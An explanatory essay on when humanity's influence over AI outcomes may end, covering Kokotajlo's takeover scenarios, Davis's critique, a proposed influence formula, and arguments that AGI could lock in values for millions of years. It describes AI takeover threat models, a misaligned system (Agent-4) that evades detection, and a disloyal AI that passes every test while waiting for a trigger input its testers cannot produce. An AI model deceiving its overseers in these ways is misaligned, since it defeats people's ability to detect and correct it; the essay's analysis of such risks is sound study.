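# When AI outcomes become locked in: estimating the date and planning around it

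## What is the point of no return for AI, and why would anyone plan around it?

The point of no return for AI is the time after which a given person or group can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. Most people who use the phrase fear that AI far more capable than today's could escape human control, and want to know how long they have to prevent it. Their answer affects ordinary decisions. Suppose a student who wants to work on AI safety has an offer, in December 2026, to start a five-year PhD next autumn. By 2032, the degree would have made the student a better researcher and a stronger candidate for jobs at universities, companies and governments. That may be worth five years if people in those jobs can still influence AI in the 2030s, but if the decisions that matter have been made by 2030, the student would probably do more good by taking a less impressive job now.

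So the student needs a date, or at least a range of dates with probabilities attached. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the day AI seizes power is the wrong date to plan around, because the chance to prevent a takeover may be gone years earlier. Different writers use the terms in this argument in different ways.

### The vocabulary

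An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Someone with "short timelines" puts most of the probability on the next few years. Two people can name different years only because they have different levels in mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sets the bar at AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. It is hard to say exactly when AI becomes AGI. In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan a route through the cloud from below, but once inside it they cannot say at which step they entered. Ord thinks this unclear period has already begun. A February 2026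 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar a bit higher, grants that the point is debatable.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, so it is defined more by its effects than its skills. Ord's examples of the threshold are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Other writers prefer an economic measure. Kokotajlo's December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* treats a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as standard: software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

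Automation of AI research is the stage at which AI systems develop better AI with little or no human labour. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the write-up of an interview from July 2026, describes a gradual loop in which AI first handles coding and simple experiments and then, potentially, more of the research. Such a loop is one possible cause of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may be fast or slow, and some people measure this by the economy too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

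An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. People fear this from unaligned (or misaligned) AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Alignment is the work of preventing that. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes such an event, in which the huge range of futures now open to humanity collapses to a much smaller set.

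### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo starts from a piece of career advice that was already common: if timelines are short, avoid plans that take long to pay off, because AI may have taken over before they do. The premise underneath is that a plan has to pay off while the person who made it still has influence. That is close to a truism, though people easily misjudge what it requires. The relevant moment is when the work takes effect, which may be well after the work is finished. Ord puts the horizon for a book at about five years, and that includes a year or more between publication and any real impact. The student's PhD has a lag of the same kind. A thesis from 2032 changes nothing until a laboratory or a government acts on it. (Research published along the way can matter sooner, which is one reason a PhD is not a pure wait.)

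The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that people can lose influence over AI before AI holds political control. Kokotajlo describes an obvious takeover as one in which AIs order humans around and monopolise violence, which everyone would notice. But AI could become impossible to stop earlier, while people still run every parliament, army and company.

The date that matters for planning therefore comes before the takeover. Strictly, the premises support only a slightly weaker conclusion. The point of no return can hardly come later than the takeover, which would itself end nearly everyone's influence, and it comes earlier if there is any realistic way to lose influence first. Kokotajlo suggests that the point of no return might come years before superhuman AGI is in use, or before the world economy doubles in four years, but the 2020 essay describes three stories in which the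 gap exists without estimating its length.

### Three ways to be too late

In one scenario, a laboratory has built but not released a superhuman AGI, and nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AGI would be strong enough to oppose theirs. The AI takeover might then take years, but Kokotajlo thinks the chance to prevent it is lost before it begins.

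The laboratory in this story has run out of time to solve the technical problem and to persuade its rivals. It can still switch off its own machine, but that would stop only one project, and the danger comes from all of them. The story therefore depends heavily on the rivals being close behind and unwilling to listen to argument. If the laboratory had a lead of several years, or if the parties had an agreement they could enforce, the same machine would not mark a point of no return. Ord thinks such an agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than people assume, because leaders who can see what existing systems do will no longer need abstract arguments to be frightened. If that is right, the approach of dangerous AI could increase some people's influence for a while, though this would still have to happen fast enough.

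In another story, which involves no superhuman machine, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and a slow takeoff is beginning. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques. So much money depends on these systems that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or to keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

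The loss in this case is political. The 2025 essay *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory turn AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do so. One reader objected that this isn't clearly a point of no return, because political will is absent now but might emerge and then disappear again. The objection seems good to me as far as it goes, and Ord suggests how political will could emerge, since mass unemployment could make slowing AI a vote-winner.

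 Dependence on AI settles the matter only if the opposition holds until something harder to reverse has happened.

The remaining story requires even less capable AI, which is good at persuasion but not much else. Persuasion tools have wrecked people's collective ability to work out what is true, and every subject has become tribal. Factions with more money and data have better tools, and their concerns take up the attention of governments and AI projects, so warnings about AI are ignored. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people working on AI risk breaks up, or gets worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans.

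In this case, people can no longer be convinced, even by a correct argument with good evidence. This is awkward for the student because it can happen without AGI or transformative AI, so a forecast of either would give no warning of it. It is also the most speculative of the three cases. The essay does not measure how far persuasion tools would have to degrade public judgement, or whether people would adapt to the tools.

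### Is the gap likely, or merely possible?

Stories can show that influence might end early, but not that it probably will. The December 2020 essay on GDP makes a more general case, using economic growth as the visible milestone. Some set of AI abilities will speed up the world economy after some delay, and some set will bring about a point of no return after a delay of its own. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the two to coincide. A single very able system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to act as the power behind a political faction, whereas an economic boom needs AI that is cheaper than workers, and then factories and products.

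European expansion is the historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone who hoped to prevent European dominance and relied on growth figures for a warning would have received it about 150 years too late.

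Kokotajlo calls this analogy far from perfect and the arguments inconclusive. The point of no return could arrive together with faster growth, or years after it. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo still thought it would probably come before the faster growth. This is a judgement about which scenarios are most likely, and the colonial case adds only a little support because it is a single example.

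The gap also appears in Kokotajlo's later work. As summarised by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues at the nonprofit research organisation AI Futures Project, describes a path to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. Someone who planned around the takeover would count the three years in between as usable, but on the 2020 argument, it might be too late to change the outcome for some or all of that time.

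### The time of action

Ord had made the underlying distinction a little earlier, about catastrophes in general. In a podcast interview, *#72*, by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord put the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact at one in six. An estimate like that needs a rule for dating slow disasters, because warming might pass some threshold in this century and civilisation might collapse in a later one. Ord dated such catastrophes by the time of action, "the time when you can do something about it", rather than the time of the event.

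An asteroid strike is the clearest example. The critical time comes before the impact, at the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect the asteroid or start storing enough food. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, because humanity loses its potential then, even though nobody has died yet. Kokotajlo quotes the remark as making basically the same point.

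The asteroid is a much easier case than AI, though. Astronomers can calculate its orbit and engineers can predict what a given rocket will do, so they could work out the last launch date. Nobody has equations like that for an AI company or a parliament. Even with the asteroid, the date depends on the remedy, since the last day to launch a rocket is probably not the last day to start storing food. Some critics go further and argue that for AI, such a date exists only relative to the options a particular person has.

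By 2026 Ord was applying the same idea directly to AI. In the July interview, Ord told Wiblin that the most important role of timelines is to answer the question "what's the deadline for getting impact done by?" Ord uses the arrival of transformative AI to mark that deadline, meaning systems able to take over the world at a time when science and technology already advance twice as fast as before. Ord's median date for its arrival is 2038.

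The arrival of transformative AI is a convenient stand-in for Kokotajlo's point of no return, but the two dates are not quite the same. The political deadlock and the ruined public debate in the stories above could both come before any system could take over the world. In those cases, 2038 would be too late a deadline, even if Ord's forecast were exactly right. It could also be too early, because if the first systems capable of a takeover turn out to be aligned, people may go on shaping what happens for years afterwards.

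### A fading influence, and other ways to lose it

Kokotajlo warns against reading "point" as a single day. Influence might decline over several years, and the decline might have started years ago. If so, the student's work would be worth less if it took effect in 2032 than in 2028, but it would still be worth something, and the student would need to estimate the difference when planning a career. *Timelines to what*, a 2026 essay, builds on this idea and treats the important decisions as a distribution over time with no deadline.

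Kokotajlo later added a note to the 2020 essay saying that nuclear wars and pandemics can also bring a point of no return. Debates about timelines and takeoff concern the AI kind, but somebody deciding about graduate school should count all of them, because a war in 2029 would ruin the plan just as thoroughly. Ord's 2020 estimates give a rough idea of the relative risks. Wiblin and colleagues report that he put the existential risk over a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Those figures cover only disasters that destroy humanity's long-term potential. A much smaller war or pandemic could still close the student's university or leave governments with no attention to spare for AI.

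## Is there really a date, and whose influence does it measure?

Zack M. Davis argued that the point of no return is a feature of somebody's plans, so it is a mistake to ask for its date as if it were a fact about the world, like the date of an election. Davis was assessing Kokotajlo's essay for the *2020 Review*, part of a yearly exercise in which members of the discussion forum LessWrong judge how well older posts have held up. Davis accepted the essay's basic point, that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but thought the essay made this mistake.

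### The falling ball

Davis's example is a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on what the rescuer has to catch it with, even though the ball falls the same way regardless. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so if it is dropped from rest, its momentum (mass times speed) is 9.8t kg m/s after t seconds. A net that holds up to 19.6 kg m/s can catch it for the first 2 seconds, and a net twice as strong can catch it for the first 4. (Davis's comment gives the limit as a force, but momentum is the quantity that grows this way.)

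The net also determines whether any time passes between the last chance to catch the ball and the impact. Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from 50 metres lands after about 3.2 seconds with a momentum of about 31 kg m/s. The owner of the stronger net can act until the ball lands, but the owner of the weaker one can do nothing for the last 1.2 seconds. Kokotajlo's claim that influence over AI may end years before a takeover is therefore about people with particular means of intervening.

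This makes it hard to use the date to choose a plan. Davis thinks it would be odd to look up the last moment for catching the ball and then decide how strong a net to buy, because the moment depends on the net. The student could make the same error by reasoning that a PhD ending in 2032 is useless because the deadline is 2030, even though the PhD might qualify them for work that still helps in 2033. To avoid this circular reasoning, the student has to set a separate deadline for each plan by asking whether what it makes possible will still work once the plan is finished.

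The date may still be a matter of fact, just as the 2 seconds are a physical fact once somebody specifies the net. Davis also objects that there may be no such answer for AI, even when the means are known.

### Draining away

People influence the development of a technology in many ways at once, and Davis expects that influence to decline gradually, with no identifiable moment when everything went wrong. A sharp cutoff would be surprising and would need an explanation. Davis adds that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss has already happened. In Davis's account, people lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

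Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this, but thought the essay had already allowed for it. The essay defined the date relative to a "we", which could be a group or even one person, whose present influence could shrink drastically, so the date need not be the same for everyone. Kokotajlo also meant the definition to exclude past losses. The baseline is the influence people have now, however much more they had five years ago, and the point of no return is when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up".

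Davis was wary of the reply "I agree, but I wasn't making that mistake", reasoning that an author who had fully understood the point would have written a different text. The essay does say that influence might fade over several years, but only near the end and as a possibility. Davis thinks this fading is what really happens, and that a single date is at best an approximation to it. The title also compares two very different things. A future historian could record when a takeover happened, because it is a physical event, but couldn't record the date it became too late in the same way, because that date depends on what one assumes people could have done.

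Another reader defended the essay as a simplified model, arguing that planners need something to reason about between the present and the catastrophe, and that a date gives them that. Davis then said that they probably didn't disagree on substance, but that an author who uses a toy model should label it as one. Kokotajlo was willing to add the label but doubted that many readers had been misled.

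Davis seems right about the concept, but Kokotajlo's career advice still holds. It requires only that some plans take longer to produce results than the influence they rely on will last, which can be true whether influence fades or stops abruptly. Davis's criticism does rule out a single date that everybody can look up.

### A definition of influence

Neither Kokotajlo nor Davis wrote down a formula. The one below is new here, and it tries to capture what they agree on.

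Take an actor, which may be a person, a company, a government or any group that can act together. At time t the actor has a set of available actions, and one of them is to carry on as usual. The actor's influence is the largest improvement in the chance of a good outcome that any of these actions would make:

influence(t) = highest P(good outcome | available action at t) − P(good outcome | carrying on as usual)

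The point of no return is the earliest time T after which influence stays below a chosen fraction f of its present level:

influence(t) < f × influence(today), for every t from T onwards

Suppose a minister today could raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 62%, an influence of 2 percentage points. If f is 10%, the point of no return comes when nothing the minister can do will ever again add as much as 0.2 percentage points.

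An action should count as available only if the actor knows enough to choose it and has the money, access and authority to carry it out. Physical possibility is too weak a test. The reader who defended Kokotajlo noted that, in the most generous sense, people could always prevent disaster, because somebody could type in the code of a friendly superintelligence. But nobody knows what to type. Under this definition, influence can rise as well as fall. Alignment researchers in 2030 will have less time left than researchers today, but they may have a much better idea of which experiments are worth running.

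The requirement that influence stays low matters because influence can come back. An official may have no influence while one party governs and a great deal after the next election. The January 2023 essay *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* considers the possibility that the important decisions about AI will come in several bursts. The official's point of no return would then fall after the last burst that the official could affect.

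The same requirement answers the objection that a lack of political will cannot mark a point of no return because political will comes and goes. The reply in the discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* was that the essay meant an irreversible condition, in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains. A government that simply has no interest in regulating AI this year is not in that condition. But a temporary lack of interest and permanent capture may be hard for those involved to tell apart. Nobody can be certain that their influence will never return, so they can only assign probabilities to the date.

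The choice of f can matter a lot. The table compares an actor whose influence halves every three years with one who keeps full influence until 2031 and then loses it all at once.

| Fraction f | Halving every 3 years, asked in December 2026 | The same decline, asked in December 2030 | Sudden loss in 2031, asked in either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2029 | December 2033 | 2031 |
| 10% | Late 2036 | Late 2040 | 2031 |
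| 1% | Late 2046 | Late 2050 | 2031 |

If influence declines smoothly, the estimated date varies by 17 years depending on which fraction of influence is chosen as the threshold. The date also moves later each time it is estimated, because Kokotajlo's baseline is the influence people have now. An actor who asks again in 2030 starts from a lower level, so the 10% mark is always about ten years away. Fixing the baseline at the 2026 level would stop the date from moving, but the choice of fraction would still be arbitrary. Neither problem arises if influence is lost suddenly.

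To the extent that influence falls steeply, there is a date a planner can use. How steeply it falls depends on the cause. A laboratory whose rivals are about to release unaligned AGI may lose nearly all its influence within months, whereas persuasion tools might take a decade to ruin public debate. An actor facing the slower decline would do better to estimate how its influence will decline over time than to estimate a single date.

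### A student, a laboratory head and a government

How easily someone can affect a decision depends on who they are and whom they can reach. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* gives the example of how many steps separate a person from the US President. According to the essay, the timing of important decisions probably doesn't differ wildly between individuals, but it could differ a fair amount between people in government and people in AI laboratories. The essay suggests that a phrase like "crunch time", meaning a concentrated period of important decisions, may make sense only for a particular group, such as people who work on AI policy in Washington.

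The student can offer labour and ideas, but depends on other people to use them. If AI systems can do alignment research better and more cheaply from 2031, most of the student's influence may vanish that year, even if governments are still in full control. The head of a leading laboratory decides what the company trains, tests and releases. This influence lasts while the company stays near the front and its systems follow instructions, but it could end at any time if the board appoints somebody else. A government can pass laws, close data centres and negotiate with other governments, perhaps until its economy and armed forces can no longer do without AI.

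The definition compares each actor's influence with their own present level, so the dates do not show who is best placed to help. Suppose, for illustration, that the student could now improve the chance of a good outcome by one in a million and the laboratory head by one in a hundred. With f at 10%, the laboratory head passes the point of no return when that influence drops to one in a thousand, which is still a thousand times what the student has today. A donor should probably care more about how much influence each person has relative to the other than about either person's deadline.

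People also disagree about whether a given actor's date has passed. *AI timelines and points of no return* holds that a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligent AI its own priority, but that this is no longer conceivable. One reader found it very easy to imagine Xi Jinping ordering a secret study of how to stop superintelligence, then demanding international negotiations and threatening nuclear war if other countries refused. The reader disliked this scenario and was unsure it would work, since a small developer might build the system anyway. The dispute is partly about what China's government would be willing to do, and so about which actions to count as available.

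Another reader of that essay thought the point of no return comes when the most powerful people lose the ability either to detect a misaligned AI system or to act against it. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, this happens when the people in charge clear a misaligned system called Agent-4 of suspicion. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the reader would put the date earlier, at the decisions that let it go wrong unnoticed, such as using too little computing power for alignment checks. The system is equally dangerous in both versions, but the date is later in the first because somebody still had the evidence and authority to act. A student outside the company would have had no say at either point.

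The choice of "we" matters for groups as well. One engineer who resigns will not stop a project, but a whole staff that refuses to work might, so the staff has influence that none of its members has alone. That influence would fall sharply once AI systems could do the staff's jobs.

Finally, the student may have a different job by 2032. What they can do then depends on what they did in the years before, and they would have more influence if they had become a government adviser, for example. The PhD decision therefore requires comparing the student's influence over time with and without the degree.

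### What lock-in means

Influence is defined in terms of an actor, but the standard definition of lock-in doesn't mention one. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. Their examples include human extinction and a future in which many independent groups set out to colonise space in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them all again.

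The uncertainty in question does not belong to anybody alive today. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random. An event locks something in if it sharply narrows this observer's forecast. (The probabilities in the definition of influence could come from the same observer, if one wanted the influence an actor really has and not what the actor believes it to be.)

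They pay special attention to global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in need not be permanent, but it should last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is. It also need not happen in any particular year. For example, a group could begin by making society stable in other ways and grow more confident of its values over several centuries.

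Ord's *The Precipice* defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires saying for whom change is impossible and which options they have. That is hard for beings designed to dislike certain changes, since they may be physically able to make a change and yet certain never to want it. This is the same as Davis's problem with the ball, and Finnveden and colleagues deal with it by asking what will probably happen instead of what anyone is able to do.

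The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he notes that it suggests a state society cannot escape, whereas in some of the most important cases the people in power could change society whenever they liked but never do. Defining lock-in as persistence in the same state is also difficult, because a loose standard of sameness would count far too much as lock-in, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck forever in the same cycle of boom and bust.

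MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence" for an effect that could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently, that we should expect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that changes how good we expect the future to be, even the very distant future. Lock-in is then a large amount of predictable path dependence. There is no sharp boundary between the two, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a reduction is "significant". "Path dependence" is less dramatic than "lock-in" and probably more accurate for most of the events people worry about.

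### Locked in and locked out

After lock-in, nothing that anyone is likely to do will make much difference to the feature in question. An actor's point of no return has passed when nothing that actor is able to do will make much difference. Because the first definition concerns what people will probably do and the second what an actor could do, either event can happen without the other. Either can also happen without an AI takeover.

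MacAskill's own hard case is a contest between the United States and China. Suppose one of them becomes the world's dominant power after developing aligned superintelligence, and its system of government then changes dramatically and repeatedly. The outcome of the contest may still affect what all the later regimes are like, and so how good the long-run future is, even though no AI has taken over and no particular regime lasts. Someone who pictures lock-in as a frozen dictatorship would say that nothing is locked in here, so we need to specify which feature we mean. The form of government in 500 years may be as uncertain as ever, even though it is permanently settled which country's institutions it grew out of. Reformers inside the dominant country may also have more influence than they ever had, while their counterparts in the defeated one may have almost none.

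Suppose that AI systems hold all the power, but disagree among themselves, run into problems they did not foresee and revise their goals as they go. Humans have lost control, and each person's point of no return has passed. Yet the long-run outcome is not locked in, because even the hyper-informed observer could not say which goals will prevail. The only thing settled is that humans will not make the decisions. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how the AI civilisation would compare with a human one. MacAskill points out that anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the long term has to make that comparison, because the AIs would probably build a growing civilisation of their own.

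A dictator with AI-run police and armed forces could lock out everyone else while keeping all their own options open. Finnveden and colleagues can describe this case because they allow a society to be stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. How much is locked in then depends on the dictator's character, since one who might still give up power leaves more futures open than one who has resolved never to reconsider.

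People can also keep formal control but lose influence in a narrower way. If AI systems advise on every important decision and catch every serious error, human skill stops mattering, though voters and ministers still choose what to aim for. This is a point of no return for an expert whose only contribution was better judgement, but not for the electorate.

The reverse case is a society that has thought about its values for centuries and remains willing to change them, but almost certainly won't. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, its values are locked in, just as they would be if someone had imposed a first guess by force. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish these two cases, and they consider this a drawback. The definition of influence does distinguish them, because people in the reflective society could still vote for something else.

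## Why might advanced AI fix the long-run future at all?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make far more durable arrangements possible than people have managed so far. No society has ever locked anything in permanently, except by dying out. Hitler's planned Thousand-Year Reich, for example, lasted 12 years. If every arrangement still ended eventually, passing the point of no return for AI might mean a few terrible centuries, after which the future would be open again.

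"AGI and Lock-in" argues that AI could fix the long-run future if two conditions hold. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The second is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution run by AGI and give it the power to defend itself. The institution could then pursue almost any values they choose for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This doesn't require superintelligence. But the institution might not be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, because developers may need more time to build AI that is stable enough.

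### Storing the values

The founders of such an institution have to leave a record of what they want, and writing is a poor way to do it. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its writers about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store a mind instead of a text. It might be an emulation of a human brain or, more probably, an AI that has discussed difficult cases with them at length. When a new dilemma arises, the institution can start up the stored mind and ask it about the case.

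A digital mind is a long string of numbers, so copying protects it from decay. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and takes the majority value for each bit, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. Running the mind reliably takes more resources than storing it, but the overhead is manageable. With error correction, a computation of w steps needs a number of steps proportional to w log(w).

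These calculations assume that errors strike each copy independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every bit stored there, so the founders would also spread copies around the world and replace any that were lost. After that, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the values.

### Keeping the institution faithful

Many institutions have kept their founding documents but ignored them. Until now, founders have had to rely on human successors, who have aims of their own. Finnveden and colleagues argue that founders could rely on AI systems instead, assuming that people can align AGI. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably, but the founders would face an easier problem than today's AI companies do. They would need only human-level systems. If they already dominated the world, they could forbid unaligned rivals and study each system for as long as they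 liked. The alignment could also be slightly imperfect, since one imperfect handover to an AI may preserve more of the founders' values than an imperfect handover in every human generation.

An aligned system's goals could still drift. It has to learn about the world to act in it, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, some of what it learns may change them. To guard against this, the institution can start a fresh copy of the stored original, tell it only what it needs to know about a decision, and ask whether it approves of what the experienced systems propose. It can give several copies the same arguments in different orders to see whether they reach the same answer. It can also periodically reset systems that do routine work to a tested state.

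These checks have gaps. After a thousand years, a fresh copy may need to learn so much before it can judge a case that the learning changes its values. A disloyal system might also pass every test and wait for an input that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody has factored. The institution could supervise systems closely whenever such an input turned up, or use tools that read a system's internal computations, if those tools become good enough.

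Another, cruder remedy is for the institution to keep its systems away from any argument that reliably turns copies against the founders' values. It could ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that fewer new dilemmas arise. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability over millions of years because a society could last that long by stagnating on Earth. Lasting for billions of years would require space travel, which would take more technology than people have now.

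They regard alignment and drift as the least certain part of their case. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show they have found every source of drift. It's also possible that everyone who does enough philosophy ends up with similar values, in which case only institutions that refused to do it could keep different values. And if people fail to align AGI, history probably won't return to normal, since misaligned AI may end up in charge.

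### Keeping everyone else out

The remaining threats come from outside the institution. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger all of humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. Machines with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could keep running until the dust cleared.

Human opponents would find it hard to do more damage. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces changed sides, but this institution would not depend on human soldiers or workers. It would also have the resources to watch everyone. In 2022, you could rent eight AI chips for about $10 an hour, and together they performed roughly as many operations per second as a human brain, or more. Finnveden and colleagues expect a future with far more AI systems than people, so assigning one AI watcher to each person would use only a small fraction of total output. The institution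 could probably manage with less surveillance, because it mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

Finnveden and colleagues consider both this step and the storage of values solid. But this step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and gaining that dominance may be the hardest part. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

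They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build an institution that its creators could not change later. Perhaps almost nobody would build one, or perhaps most people would come to agree about what is good after thinking for long enough. In either case, the future would depend much less on what happens this century. They also do not claim that lock-in would take deliberate effort. Values might settle by themselves once people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing and AI could serve any goal equally well.

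### An AGI-enforced constitution

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a country or alliance that becomes dominant after the arrival of AGI and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It builds its military and police robots to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI in disputed cases and to stop anyone from building disloyal robots. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares consulting the AGI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

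Constitutions usually change because someone comes along who wants to change them. The other mechanisms in MacAskill's essay would remove most of the people and events that have caused such changes.

Leaders die, and their successors have different ideas. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But ageing may matter less than this example implies. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age. This suggests that most dictators lose power in some other way first, so immortality would help a ruler little unless he could also prevent coups and invasions.

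New citizens can also change a constitution, because they don't fully inherit their parents' values. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and their designers will choose what those minds value. A dictator who could design a loyal population would not need to spy on it. A democracy with good intentions could also fix its values this way. If moral progress depends on young people growing up with different views from their parents, a generation that designs its successors to share its morality may end that progress without meaning to.

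Existing citizens can also change their minds, unless they have given up the ability. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who edits their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove their loyalty to a party or their disgust at a forbidden opinion. If these people live for a very long time and hold power, their choice affects everyone else.

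Inventions can change a society's values even when nobody intends it. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. Better forecasting would also let rulers avoid many of the mistakes that led their predecessors to lose power.

Foreign countries are another source of change. Japan had almost given up guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such foreign pressure. If several powers survive, each could still keep its own system as long as defence is much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them, but MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent if it still holds at technological maturity. Two powers could also sign a treaty and have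 AGI enforce it in both countries, provided each could inspect the other's machines.

Defence might matter most in space. If settlers can hold a star system against any attacker, its first owners may keep it forever, so how people first divide up the stars would shape everything afterwards. Letting people keep whatever they reach first would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. People could face this choice soon after AI speeds up technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach.

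### Hasn't history always been in flux?

Every empire and ideology so far has changed or disappeared, so one might expect anything people build with AGI to do the same. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post about an earlier book by MacAskill, calls the claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious.

MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows only that a period of flux can end. Friction makes the ball settle, and the argument requires a mechanism that would stabilize history in a similar way. The listed mechanisms are meant to fill that role, so the strength of the reply depends on them.

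Holden Karnofsky drew up a similar list in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and named lock-in as one of the series' two weakest points. The essay gives several reasons why past dictators failed to keep things as they were: they aged and died, new generations replaced old ones, they could not monitor everything, natural events upset their plans, and most modern governments wanted to improve society more than to freeze it. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these causes, especially in a society of "digital people", meaning minds that run on computers. Whoever controlled the servers could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever a key feature changed.

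In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that lasting a long time is different from keeping the same values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software can last forever, but it consistently rots.

That is a good objection to anyone who relies on immortality alone, but Finnveden and colleagues rely on checks against a stored original, which cities and firms have never had. The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. An old program usually stops working because its environment has changed, even though its code is the same. A perfectly preserved mind could have the same trouble in a world its founders would not recognise, which may be why the argument depends so heavily on stagnation.

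Some people who doubt that anything lasts make an exception for human extinction, because it would be permanent. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and the case for it assumes that the replacements would not be much better than humans. Making that comparison means accepting that an event this century can predictably affect how good a far-future civilisation is.

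### Competition

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive. A government with total control at home can still lose a war, and better technology gives its enemies better weapons too. He suggests three ways this threat might end. The first country to automate science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by agreement, or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

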